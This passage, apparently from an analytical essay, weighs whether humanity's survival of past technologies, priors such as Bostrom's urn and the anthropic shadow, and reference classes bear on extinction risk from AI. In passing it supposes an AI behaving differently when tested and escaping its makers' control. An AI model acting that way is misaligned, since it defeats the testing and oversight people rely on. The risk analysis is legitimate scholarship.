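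The blogger algon33, in *The doomers were right* (2025), disputes the examples themselves. Rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people who met in them did help to organise the Glorious Revolution in England and the revolution in France. Socrates worried that writing would weaken memory, and critics of television thought it would make people worse at reading difficult books. The blogger argues that these critics correctly foresaw the effects, and that later generations stopped minding. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the critics as fools. But the blogger chose the examples, and it would be easy to assemble a rival set of warnings that proved wrong. Opponents of the game Dungeons & Dragons, for instance, said that it would lead players into satanism, and it did not. More importantly, societies absorbed the harms described in the essay, so predicting them correctly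 shows no particular skill at predicting extinction.

The nearest thing to a systematic count of false alarms comes from environmental and health regulation. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later research showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. Only four cases met this standard: the American swine flu programme of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

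This makes published lists of false alarms unreliable, since most of the entries did not belong there. It does not show that only four warnings in 88 are false, because the definition leaves out scares on which no regulator acted, such as the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, which most people would call a false alarm. The cases also concern things like chemicals and medicines, and none of the four was a forecast of doom. A proper base rate would require a list of warnings that someone drew up before knowing how they turned out.

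A warning can be evidence of danger even if most warnings are false. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 new technologies would cause a disaster if nobody acted, and that critics warn about 18 of those 20 and about 180 of the 980 harmless ones.

- Share of warnings that are false: 180/198 ≈ 91%
- Bayes factor of a warning: (18/20) / (180/980) = 4.9
- Probability of disaster before the warning: 20/1,000 = 2%
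- Probability of disaster after it: 18/198 ≈ 9%

In this example, ten warnings in eleven are false, yet a warning should still more than quadruple our estimate of the probability of disaster. The numbers are invented, but they show that sceptics need to establish more than a high rate of false alarms. If critics also warned about 90% of the harmless technologies, the Bayes factor would be 1 and a warning would be no evidence of danger. Landau-Taylor comes close to this claim when he argues that public demand for stories of technological doom far exceeds the supply of real cases. But he also names several frightening possibilities that never caught on with the public, including engineered pandemics. This gives some reason to doubt that people raise the alarm about everything, and suggests that popular fear can also be too weak.

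A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, suggested that people are applying a narrower rule, which is to distrust a warning when the person giving it gains from being believed. This seems sensible, but people can also gain when a danger is ignored. Hansen and Tickner report that companies have recruited scientists and politicians to cast doubt on evidence that their products were dangerous.

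### Low danger, prevention and luck

The record of the technologies themselves looks better for optimists, since humanity has survived all of them. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking mainly of nuclear weapons and control of the climate, wrote that our species had faced similar tests and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". The physicist Michael Nielsen quotes the passage in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) and largely agrees about the past. But von Neumann did not explain where the ability came from, and the explanation matters to anyone deciding whether to relax a precaution.

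| Why people survived | If they had taken no precautions | If they took the same precautions again | What it suggests about precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low danger | Probably no disaster | Probably no disaster | Some could go |
| Prevention | Probably a disaster | Probably no disaster | Keep them |
| Luck | Probably a disaster | Quite possibly a disaster | Strengthen them |

The record looks the same in all three rows because no disaster occurred in any of them. Prevention is especially easy to mistake for low danger, because a warning that persuades people to act will look exaggerated afterwards. Nielsen makes the related point that a strong enough argument that AI could destroy humanity would probably change what people do, and so help prevent that.

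Sometimes people who took no precautions provide a comparison. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten had expected the Y2K bug to do serious damage because they estimated that about half of small businesses, representing a quarter of the economy, had done nothing about it. Little went wrong even at those businesses. This suggests that the danger was lower than many feared, unless the makers of the businesses' software had already fixed it. A danger that threatens everyone at once allows no such comparison, so explaining why the harm did not occur requires other evidence.

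Older cases may also be a poor guide because the most destructive technology available keeps getting more destructive. Landau-Taylor and *Memetic Judo #1* agree on this, although they draw opposite lessons about AI.

### Nuclear weapons

In their Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which they believe a state came close to using nuclear weapons. In 1979 the American warning system treated a training tape as a real attack. A faulty computer chip caused another alert seven months later, and in 1995 Russia mistook a research rocket for a possible attack.

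Several of the incidents happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States told Moscow that its navy would drop practice depth charges to make Soviet submarines surface, but nobody passed this on to the submarines, which carried nuclear torpedoes. Aboard one of them, B-59, Captain Valentin Savitsky could not reach headquarters and thought that war might have begun. A fellow officer later recalled Savitsky shouting that they would "blast them now". Three senior officers had to agree before B-59 could fire a nuclear torpedo, while the other three submarines needed only two. One of these officers on B-59, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to wait for orders.

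That same month an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles, and each pilot could physically fire one without anyone else's consent.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals who used their own judgement, often against protocol, prevented several disasters. They caution that, because governments keep so much secret, their list may be complete or a small part of a much longer one. Andrew Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, also counts 13 close calls, but with accidental or unauthorised detonation. Lewis and colleagues excluded weapons accidents, so the matching totals do not confirm each other.

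The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is less alarmed. Since 1945, eight more states have built nuclear weapons and nuclear powers have been involved in many crises and even wars, but nobody has used the weapons. Gavin suggests that the Cuban crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war. Some of the close calls look less close on inspection. Another submarine captain in 1962 ordered his nuclear torpedoes readied mainly because he feared that the political officer on board would report him for hesitating. On B-59, the rule that three officers must agree was a precaution that worked.

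Other sceptics about AI doom give the credit to government. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) points to civilian control of atomic energy from 1946, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the treaties that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The commission is a weak example, since it oversees civilian reactors and materials, not the arsenal. But treaties and military controls presumably helped, and Mueller agrees that society can restrain a dangerous invention once it decides to.

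Prevention and luck therefore both seem to have helped avert nuclear war, though historians disagree about how much each contributed. Low danger better explains why humanity would have survived even if a nuclear war had happened. Landau-Taylor thinks survivors would rebuild even after a war that killed a hundred million people. If so, the bomb is a poor test of whether people can survive a technology able to kill everyone.

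The history of nuclear weapons does not support relaxing precautions about AI. Governments guard these weapons more heavily than almost anything else they own, and alarming failures have still occurred. At most, the record shows that people can live with a very dangerous technology for eighty years while keeping it under strict control.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere, release chlorine and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Several countries soon banned most CFC sprays, but production for other uses continued. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, which models had not predicted. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed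 them to cut production and later to end it. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

Ozone depletion is one of the clearest historical cases of prevention. The chemistry was sound, the damage had begun, and it slowed after people stopped making the chemicals responsible. But some people remember it as a false alarm. One of Alexander's readers complained that those who deny climate change cite both ozone and Y2K as examples of experts crying wolf.

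Efforts to prevent ozone loss from CFCs came late and benefited from some luck. The European Environment Agency's *EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making* (2002) includes CFCs in a study of cases in which officials faced scientific uncertainty or ignored clear evidence of harm. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen said in his 1995 Nobel lecture that if industry had happened to use bromine compounds instead of CFCs, severe ozone loss would have spread worldwide in the 1970s, before anyone was ready for it.

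Precautions stopped the harm to the ozone layer, so the case counts against relaxing them. It is better evidence for the optimists' other claim, that people fix problems as they emerge, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The damage built up over decades, instruments could measure it, and a fairly small number of companies made the chemicals and could sell substitutes. Someone who expects AI to follow the same course has to argue that its harms would also be gradual and visible, and that there would be time to respond.

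### Recombinant DNA

Also in 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. They worried, for example, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. The journalist Michael Rogers, in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, covered the four-day meeting that followed at Asilomar in California, where 140 researchers gathered to draft safety guidelines. The public argument was less restrained, with the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warning of "monsters".

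In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for recombinant DNA research that required sealed laboratories for the riskier work and, for many experiments, weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers then tested the danger by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Based on this and other evidence, the institutes began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, and within a few years most routine experiments needed no special approval.

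The danger from these experiments was evidently low. But the absence of an epidemic in 1977 was weak evidence of this, because strict containment would have made an epidemic unlikely even if the bacteria had been dangerous. The mouse experiments were much stronger evidence because dangerous bacteria would probably have made the mice ill. Decades of safe work after the rules loosened are further evidence.

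That verdict applies to the experiments people were doing then, not to everything the technique makes possible. Nielsen notes that researchers later accidentally made mousepox far deadlier, and that further work made it lethal even to vaccinated mice.

Recombinant DNA is the best precedent here for taking precautions with AI and later dropping them. But researchers relaxed the rules only after they had contained the hazard and tested it, and only for the experiments that passed. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which dismisses fears of an AI takeover, still names recombinant DNA among the technologies that needed a regulatory framework. Testing may also be harder for AI, because a system that can make plans, unlike a bacterium, might behave differently when it is being tested.

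### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that one would set fire to the air. The explosion might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the heat this released would make more nuclei fuse, until the fire had spread around the world. Hans Bethe did the calculations and soon concluded that this would not happen. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the physics in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*.

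The argument compares two rates at each temperature T. Fusion adds energy to the hot air at a rate P_fusion(T), and the air loses energy as radiation, mostly when fast electrons swerve near nuclei, at a rate P_radiation(T). The fire can sustain itself only if

P_fusion(T) > P_radiation(T).

The 1946 report found that the air would always lose more energy through radiation than it gained from fusion, even on assumptions that favored fusion. Any region that the bomb ignited would therefore cool down before it could ignite the next.

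Survival in this case shows that the danger of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere was low, and physicists had good reason to believe this before the first test in July 1945. Teller's fear was reasonable until the calculations were done.

Such calculations can be mistaken. The 1946 report on atmospheric ignition recommended further work because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1954, American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, largely because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The people who worked on atmospheric ignition could in principle have overlooked a reaction too, although they had left a margin for error and later tests supported their conclusion.

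Physicists dispelled the fear in this case by calculating from well-tested laws. The equivalent of those laws for AI would be a trusted theory that predicts how a system more capable than its makers will behave. Narayanan and Kapoor find no such theory, so a sceptic who cites this case to argue for relaxing precautions about AI has no calculation to offer in place of those precautions.

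## Turning a record of survival into a probability

The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere could calculate the danger before the first test. Where no theory allows this, an estimator can still count the frightening inventions that people have survived and use that count to estimate the risk from the next one. The base rate in such a record is zero, so the estimator needs a method that gives a higher figure. The insurer of the town's new library has the same problem, with a record of 30 buildings and no collapses.

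### A formula for disasters that have not happened

Suppose every building has the same unknown probability p of collapsing. The chance that all 30 stay up is then (1 − p)³⁰, which is 97% if p is 0.1%, 74% if p is 1% and 4% if p is 10%. The record is therefore strong evidence for 0.1% over 10%, with a Bayes factor of about 23, but very weak evidence for 0.1% over 1%, with a factor of only 1.3.

To get a single estimate, the insurer needs a prior over all the possible values of p. Statisticians often use the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), in which each value of p has a weight proportional to

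pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹.

The average value of p under this prior is a/(a + b). Surviving n cases multiplies each weight by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of surviving them all. The new weights are proportional to pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻¹, which is the distribution Beta(a, b + n). Its average is the estimated probability that the next case ends in disaster:

a / (a + b + n).

In effect, the insurer adds *a* imaginary disasters and *b* imaginary survivals to the real record. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and gives an estimate of 1/(*n* + 2). The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight on values near 0 and near 1 and gives an estimate of 0.5/(*n* + 1). A sceptic might choose Beta(1, 999), which starts from an average risk of one in a thousand.

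| Prior | No record yet | 7 survivals | 30 survivals | 81 survivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 11% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.61% |
| Sceptical, Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.099% | 0.097% | 0.093% |

The sceptic's estimate barely changes, because 81 real survivors add little to 999 imaginary ones. An insurer could justify a similar prior with records from other towns, which have thousands of buildings and few collapses. Nobody has a comparable record for inventions that could have ended humanity, so a sceptic has to justify the 999 in some other way. The other two priors are strange too, because anyone who held either of them before the first threatening invention would have given it an even chance of killing everyone.

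### How the counting rule changes the answer

In 2023 Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, used the Jeffreys prior to estimate the chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction within fifty years. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.) He went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, picked out those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction, and counted them in three ways.

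| What counts as one case | Implied number of cases | Estimated risk | Risk at which a clean record would have only a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each invention on the list | About 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| Each fairly distinct category of invention | About 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Each invention, with the total inferred from today's technologies | About 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

For the last row, Freitas-Groff calculated the share of today's emerging technologies with plausible claims of extinction risk attached to them, and used it to estimate how many past technologies would have seemed as threatening. The numbers of cases can be calculated from the estimates. For example, an estimate of 0.61% implies 81 cases, because 0.5/(81 + 1) is 0.61%. The last column uses a different formula, 1 − 0.01^(1/n), where n is the number of cases, and implies the same numbers.

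The highest estimate is ten times the lowest, although all three use the same prior and the same history without an extinction. The counting rule also determines how strong the evidence from that history is. Surviving 81 inventions favours a 1% risk over a 10% risk by a factor of about 2,250, compared with a factor of about two for surviving seven.

Neither extreme is obviously right. Counting every improved rifle as a new invention can make the list long even if people haven't survived many separate dangers. But a count by category might treat dynamite and the hydrogen bomb as one case, which discards what people learned by surviving the second. Judging which inventions would have seemed threatening at the time is also subjective, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges.

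The estimates for extinction within ten years are slightly lower, at 0.5% to 5.9%, apparently because more inventions have been around for ten years than for fifty, which gives more survivals to count. If so, the gap does not measure how risk builds up over time.

Freitas-Groff suggests treating all these figures as a rough upper bound, because they start from an even chance of extinction and leave out other evidence, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have already survived. That seems right for a typical threatening invention. But the figures are an upper bound on the risk from AI only if AI is no more dangerous than the typical invention on the list, and the people who worry most about AI believe it is more dangerous.

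### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Humanity's longest record of survival concerns natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the risk from all natural causes combined, including any that nobody has thought of. They assumed that the yearly rate of extinction is constant, in which case the probability of surviving for a given time is

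e^(−rate × years).

Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, their chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, and at 1 in 87,000 it would have been one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. These are probabilities of the evidence given the rate, not of the rate given the evidence, so someone who started out convinced of a high rate might still believe in one, although a factor of a million would outweigh most prior convictions.

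A longer record, counted from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, lowers the second figure to 1 in 870,000, but this requires treating earlier human species as part of the same record. The limits also fit what is known about other species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the highest extinction rate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 per million species-years.

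By a recent estimate, a supervolcano erupts about every 17,000 years. If each eruption killed everyone, people would almost certainly not be here, so most such eruptions are evidently survivable. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, which happened about 74,000 years ago.

The limit covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. An asteroid is no more likely to hit the Earth this year than in the Stone Age, so surviving the Stone Age is evidence about the risk from asteroids, but not about the risk from nuclear weapons. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 would have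 been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural risks.

The same method gives a very weak result for man-made dangers. About 81 years have passed since people first used nuclear weapons in 1945 (the match with the 81 inventions is a coincidence). An extinction rate of 2.8% a year would still have left a 10% chance of surviving that long, since e^(−0.028 × 81) is about 0.1. The years since 1945 therefore cannot rule out a rate that would make extinction within the next hundred years about 94% likely. The comparable limit for natural causes is 1 in 87,000 a year, about 2,500 times lower, because the record is about 2,500 times longer.

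### Bostrom's urn and the assumption of exchangeability

The beta formula uses the number of inventions survived, but not which inventions they were or when they came. This is reasonable if the cases are exchangeable, meaning alike enough that their order and identity don't matter. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series of cases this way must reason as though each had the same unknown chance of disaster. Exchangeability therefore lets someone estimate the risk of AI from the record of guns and pesticides.

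The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls but no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. He supports this by asking what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Before physicists investigated, nobody knew that a bomb would need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce.

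The example shows that physics, not caution, ruled out homemade nuclear bombs. It does not show that the urn contains a black ball, since an urn without one would have produced the same draws. Bostrom considers that question open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there is none. He also sets the threshold for a black ball much lower than extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's people or a halving of the world economy that lasts more than a decade.

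Suppose the urn holds 1,000 balls, and someone thinks it equally likely that exactly one is black or that none are. If there is a black ball, the chance of missing it in 81 draws is 919/1,000, or about 92%. Drawing 81 safe balls therefore lowers the probability that the urn contains a black ball only from 50% to 48%. The next draw has about a 0.05% chance of being black. Someone can therefore consistently think that the next invention is almost certainly safe and that a disastrous one may well come eventually. If the urn held only 100 balls, the same 81 draws would lower the probability of a black ball from 50% to 16%. The conclusion thus depends on how much remains to be invented, which nobody knows.

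Later in the paper, Bostrom makes the urn more realistic. He gives the balls different textures that correlate with their colours, so people get clues about a ball before they pull it out. He ties some balls together, so that pulling one drags out others, and he makes the urn tubular, because some technologies have to come before others. He uses these changes to discuss whether people can delay dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones, but they also undermine exchangeability. If a ball feels different from all the earlier ones, their colours are a poorer guide to its colour. A safe run near the top of the tube is also weak evidence about the balls deeper down if those balls differ from the ones near the top.

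Two hypotheses show how this can make the record uninformative about AI. Under the first, every invention carries a 0.1% risk of extinction. The second is the same, except that the risk is 20 percentage points higher for machines more capable than people. The chance of surviving 81 earlier inventions is 0.999⁸¹, or 92%, under both hypotheses. The Bayes factor is therefore exactly 1, and it would still be 1 after a thousand more safe, ordinary inventions. Someone who began with even odds between the two hypotheses would keep them, and would estimate the risk from AI at about 10%.

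The record does refute a third hypothesis, that every threatening invention carries a 20% risk. If that were true, the chance of surviving 81 of them would be about one in 70 million. But hardly anyone who fears AI believes this. They fear AI because they think it differs from earlier inventions.

A sceptic can reply that exceptions of this kind are too easy to make. People could have made one for atomic bombs in 1945 and another for recombinant DNA in 1974. Suppose people had singled out seven earlier inventions in this way and given each a 20% chance of causing extinction. If they had been right about the risks, humanity would have had only a 21% chance of surviving all seven. Survival would be nearly five times as likely if such exceptions mean nothing. Someone who started with even odds between these two views would lower their estimate of the risk from AI from about 10% to about 3.6%.

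This reply considerably strengthens the track-record argument because it uses the record against the reasoning behind the fear of AI, not just against a claim about inventions in general. It still assumes exchangeability, but now between the reasons for treating particular inventions as exceptions. The fears about atomic bombs concerned the size of an explosion, while the fear about AI concerns a machine that plans around the people trying to control it. Anyone who thinks the reason for fearing AI is much better should give less weight to the seven survivals, but would need a further argument to give them none.

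### Whether survivors can count their survival as evidence

The calculations so far have treated survival like any other observation. Some philosophers and scientists have argued that this is a mistake, because if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Distortions of evidence that arise because only survivors can inspect the record are called observation selection effects.

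Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that selection makes people underestimate the frequency of the worst disasters. They imagine a supervolcanic eruption with probability P in some past period, and a probability Q that humanity survives if it happens. Given that people exist today, the probability that the eruption occurred is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. The real probability is 50%, so an estimate based on what survivors find would be 5.5 times too low. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical frequencies for events that would certainly kill everyone. They discuss natural hazards such as asteroids and exploding stars, but the logic would apply equally to inventions.

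Suppose an event has a probability of either 0.5 or 0.1. If it happens, it has a 90% chance of killing all observers. Now suppose people look back and find that it did not happen.

- Chance of no event: 0.5 on the dangerous hypothesis and 0.9 on the safer one. This favours the safer hypothesis by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.
- Chance that people survive, with or without the event: 0.55 and 0.91. This favours the safer hypothesis by about 1.65.
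- Chance of no event, taking survival for granted: 0.5/0.55 ≈ 0.91 and 0.9/0.91 ≈ 0.99. This favours the safer hypothesis by about 1.09.

The first factor is the product of the other two. A person who started with even odds should now give the safer hypothesis a probability of 64% if survival counts as evidence, but only 52% if they take survival for granted. For an event that always kills everyone, the last factor would be 1 and a clean record would provide no evidence. The estimate from 81 threatening inventions under the Jeffreys prior would then return from 0.61% to its starting value of 50%.

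The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survival is itself evidence about the risk, and that counting it cancels out the selection effect. Long survival is evidence that dangerous events are rare. Given survival, however, the observed frequency of such events suggests a higher true rate. Together these effects leave the best estimate close to the observed frequency, as in ordinary statistics. Thomas thinks that supporters of the anthropic shadow have considered the second effect and neglected the first.

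The mathematics is short. Suppose each of n periods has a probability p of an eruption, and each eruption has a probability q of sparing humanity. If survivors find k eruptions, the probability of that history is proportional to

pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ.

The last factor does not contain p, so it cancels when we compare two values of p. The remaining factors are the formula for the probability of getting k heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

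Suppose survivors look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, again with q = 0.1. If we take their survival as given, that history favours an eruption probability of 1/2 over one of 1/11 by a factor of 3.9, which makes the claim of a 5.5-fold underestimate appealing. But people would have had only about a 0.14% chance of surviving all 11 periods if the probability were 1/2, compared with 39% if it were 1/11. When we include the chance of survival, the evidence favours 1/11 by a factor of about 72. Survivors would typically find eruptions in far fewer than half of the periods if the probability were 1/2, but this doesn't mean that people who find few eruptions should infer a probability of 1/2.

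Defenders of the shadow can accept this algebra and still say that people may not treat their own existence as evidence. Thomas replies by imagining Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. Jill could have discovered that a volcano had wiped out the Earthlings, so nobody would object if she took their survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, an Earthling, knows everything she knows about the Earth's history. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see why that should change what he can conclude about how rare eruptions are.

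Ordinary survivorship bias works differently. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are little evidence for the diet, because the researcher could have found such people even if the diet had no effect. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be excellent evidence. Thomas uses the contrast to show that a selected sample can still be informative, though he does not claim that humanity's case is exactly like either example.

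*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the EA Forum, uses a bet to argue that survival is evidence about risk. You play Russian roulette with one of two guns, chosen at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You survive the first round and must play again, with either the same gun or the other one. If survival were no evidence, you would have no reason to prefer keeping your gun. But a player who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while a player who switches has about a 0.1% chance, because they must use the dangerous gun once. A player who ignores the evidence from the first round could therefore switch and almost certainly die.

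A commenter on the essay defended a "worm's-eye view", on which people should take their survival for granted because they can only observe worlds that contain them. The commenter later withdrew the argument. The essay allows that the shadow could return if there were a great many inhabited planets and if people regarded themselves as a random sample of only those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. It considers the second assumption arbitrary, since nobody has a principled way of saying which alien civilisations are at the same point as ours.

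Thomas also expects disagreement about one of his premises. A fatal catastrophe affects how many people ever live. On some theories, learning which of those people you are should make you favour worlds with few people. You should then no longer be 50% confident that a fair coin will land heads if the result affects the size of the population. Thomas prefers to match beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations and not to worry about what someone should believe before knowing who or where they are. This is reasonable, because people are much surer that fair coins land heads half the time than they are of any theory about which observer they might have been.

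### How much a correction for selection would matter

Some researchers have corrected for selection, and the corrections turn out to be fairly small. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered cosmic disasters that would destroy whole regions of space. They used the date of the Earth's formation as evidence instead of human survival, because any observers will find that their own species has survived so far. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before a disaster struck. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded with 95% confidence that these disasters happen less often than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas calculates that simply counting survival would have given 4.5 billion years, so the correction changes the answer by less than a factor of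 two.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also corrected their limit on natural extinction. They assumed that early humans had to take a further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. If that step had a constant chance of happening each year, the correction loosens the limit by less than a factor of two, however slow the step. This is because if extinction were very likely each year, the few species to reach science would have done so unusually fast and would find a short history behind them, whereas humans find a long one.

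The correction is large only if science takes a nearly fixed amount of time to develop. If it always took 200,000 years, everyone able to ask the question would find at least 200,000 years of survival, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because human development varied widely between regions. Art and advanced tools had appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks even the smaller correction is unnecessary, because it ignores what people learn from their species having lasted long enough to produce scientists. For practical purposes, the two sides agree about the danger from nature.

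Selection effects also matter less for disasters that would leave survivors. In the example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, suppose the event killed everyone only 10% of the time. A clean record would then favour the safer hypothesis by a factor of 1.73 for someone who takes survival for granted, and 1.8 for someone who counts it as evidence. Most nuclear wars would probably leave somebody alive, so the absence of one since 1945 is evidence about nuclear war on almost any view of selection, even if it is weaker evidence about extinction.

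Rejecting the anthropic shadow allows optimists to count every invention that people have survived, but it gives them no reason to think that AI belongs with those inventions. The two hypotheses that differ only about machines more capable than people still explain the record equally well.

### What close calls add

Survivors who discover a close call in their past learn something that a clean record could not have shown them. In the earlier example of an event that kills everyone 90% of the time, people might find that the event did happen and that they survived it. This discovery favours the dangerous hypothesis under both views of selection, by a factor of 5 if survival counts as evidence and by 8.3 if they take survival for granted.

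Real close calls are harder to interpret because nobody knows how likely each was to end in disaster. A long list of close calls suggests that dangerous situations arise often, but also that people usually get through them. Similarly, in a version of Ćirković and colleagues' model with several possible disasters, survivors who have seen many disasters can infer that each was probably not very lethal.

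If each of the 13 nuclear incidents from the Chatham House report had independently had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the world would have had an 88% chance of avoiding one. At 5% each, it would have had a 51% chance, and at 16% only a 10% chance. Applying the beta formula to these incidents with the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/(13 + 1), or 3.6% per incident. This estimate depends on the same assumptions as before, but a training tape mistaken for an attack and a submarine captain preparing to fire are not obviously exchangeable, and the list may be incomplete.

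Experts who know these incidents well still disagree about the danger. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a set of near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also cites Mueller and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who think the probability of such a war was always very low. Someone who shares Mueller's view could argue that officers and leaders had strong reasons to stop short of war, so a list of alarms greatly exaggerates how close anyone came to it.

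Close calls are still more useful than another entry on a list of survived inventions, because investigators can ask whether prevention or luck averted disaster. Close calls with AI would be even more useful, because they would involve the technology people want to predict rather than nuclear weapons or volcanoes. An AI system that escaped its makers' control and was caught would help us estimate how often this happens and how well people respond. It would be weaker evidence about a more capable system, which might not be caught.

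## Comparisons with new species, organisations and faulty products, and how they are pooled

Freitas-Groff's 2023 survey uses six reference classes: inventions, newly arrived species, known threats of human extinction, large organisations, faulty products and existing AI systems. For each class he collected published counts and estimates, such as tallies of lost animals, frequencies of asteroid impacts, American product recall records and a public database of AI incidents.

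He used these to estimate two outcomes within fifty years of the arrival of superhuman AI. One is human extinction. The other is the share of the resources now available to people that AI would control, which need not be bad, since AI might manage them for people's benefit. The figures for extinction are:

| Reference class | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
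| Earlier inventions | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Faulty products | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| AI incidents | 0 to 0.5% | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |

The survey's summary puts the top of the range for AI incidents at 0.1%, but that figure covers ten years. The highest annual rate comes to about 0.5% over fifty years. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, with extra weight on some entries. The geometric mean is usually far more sensitive to very low estimates.

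### The arrival of a more capable species

Freitas-Groff gives the species comparison the most weight. Many arguments that superhuman AI would seize resources are about intelligent agents in general, so the behaviour of earlier intelligent species gives some evidence on whether those arguments are right.

The 67% is the share of megafauna genera that disappeared after humans arrived. Megafauna are large animals, usually those over 45 kg, and a genus is a group of closely related species. The share is 50% if species are counted instead, and 16% if the measure is the share of all mammal species that may die out within the next hundred years.

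Humans may be unusual, so Freitas-Groff also averaged these figures over humans and their relatives. There are eight living species of great ape, and he knows of no extinctions that the other seven have caused. Dividing 50% by eight gives 6.25% for an average great ape, and dividing it by about 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. Anyone who fears AI because it would outthink everything else will reject this step. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled whether mice survive. On that view only the human case counts, which leaves a sample of one. That case dominates the average anyway, since the four undivided human figures supply more than 80% of the total in a simple average of the 17 figures Freitas-Groff lists.

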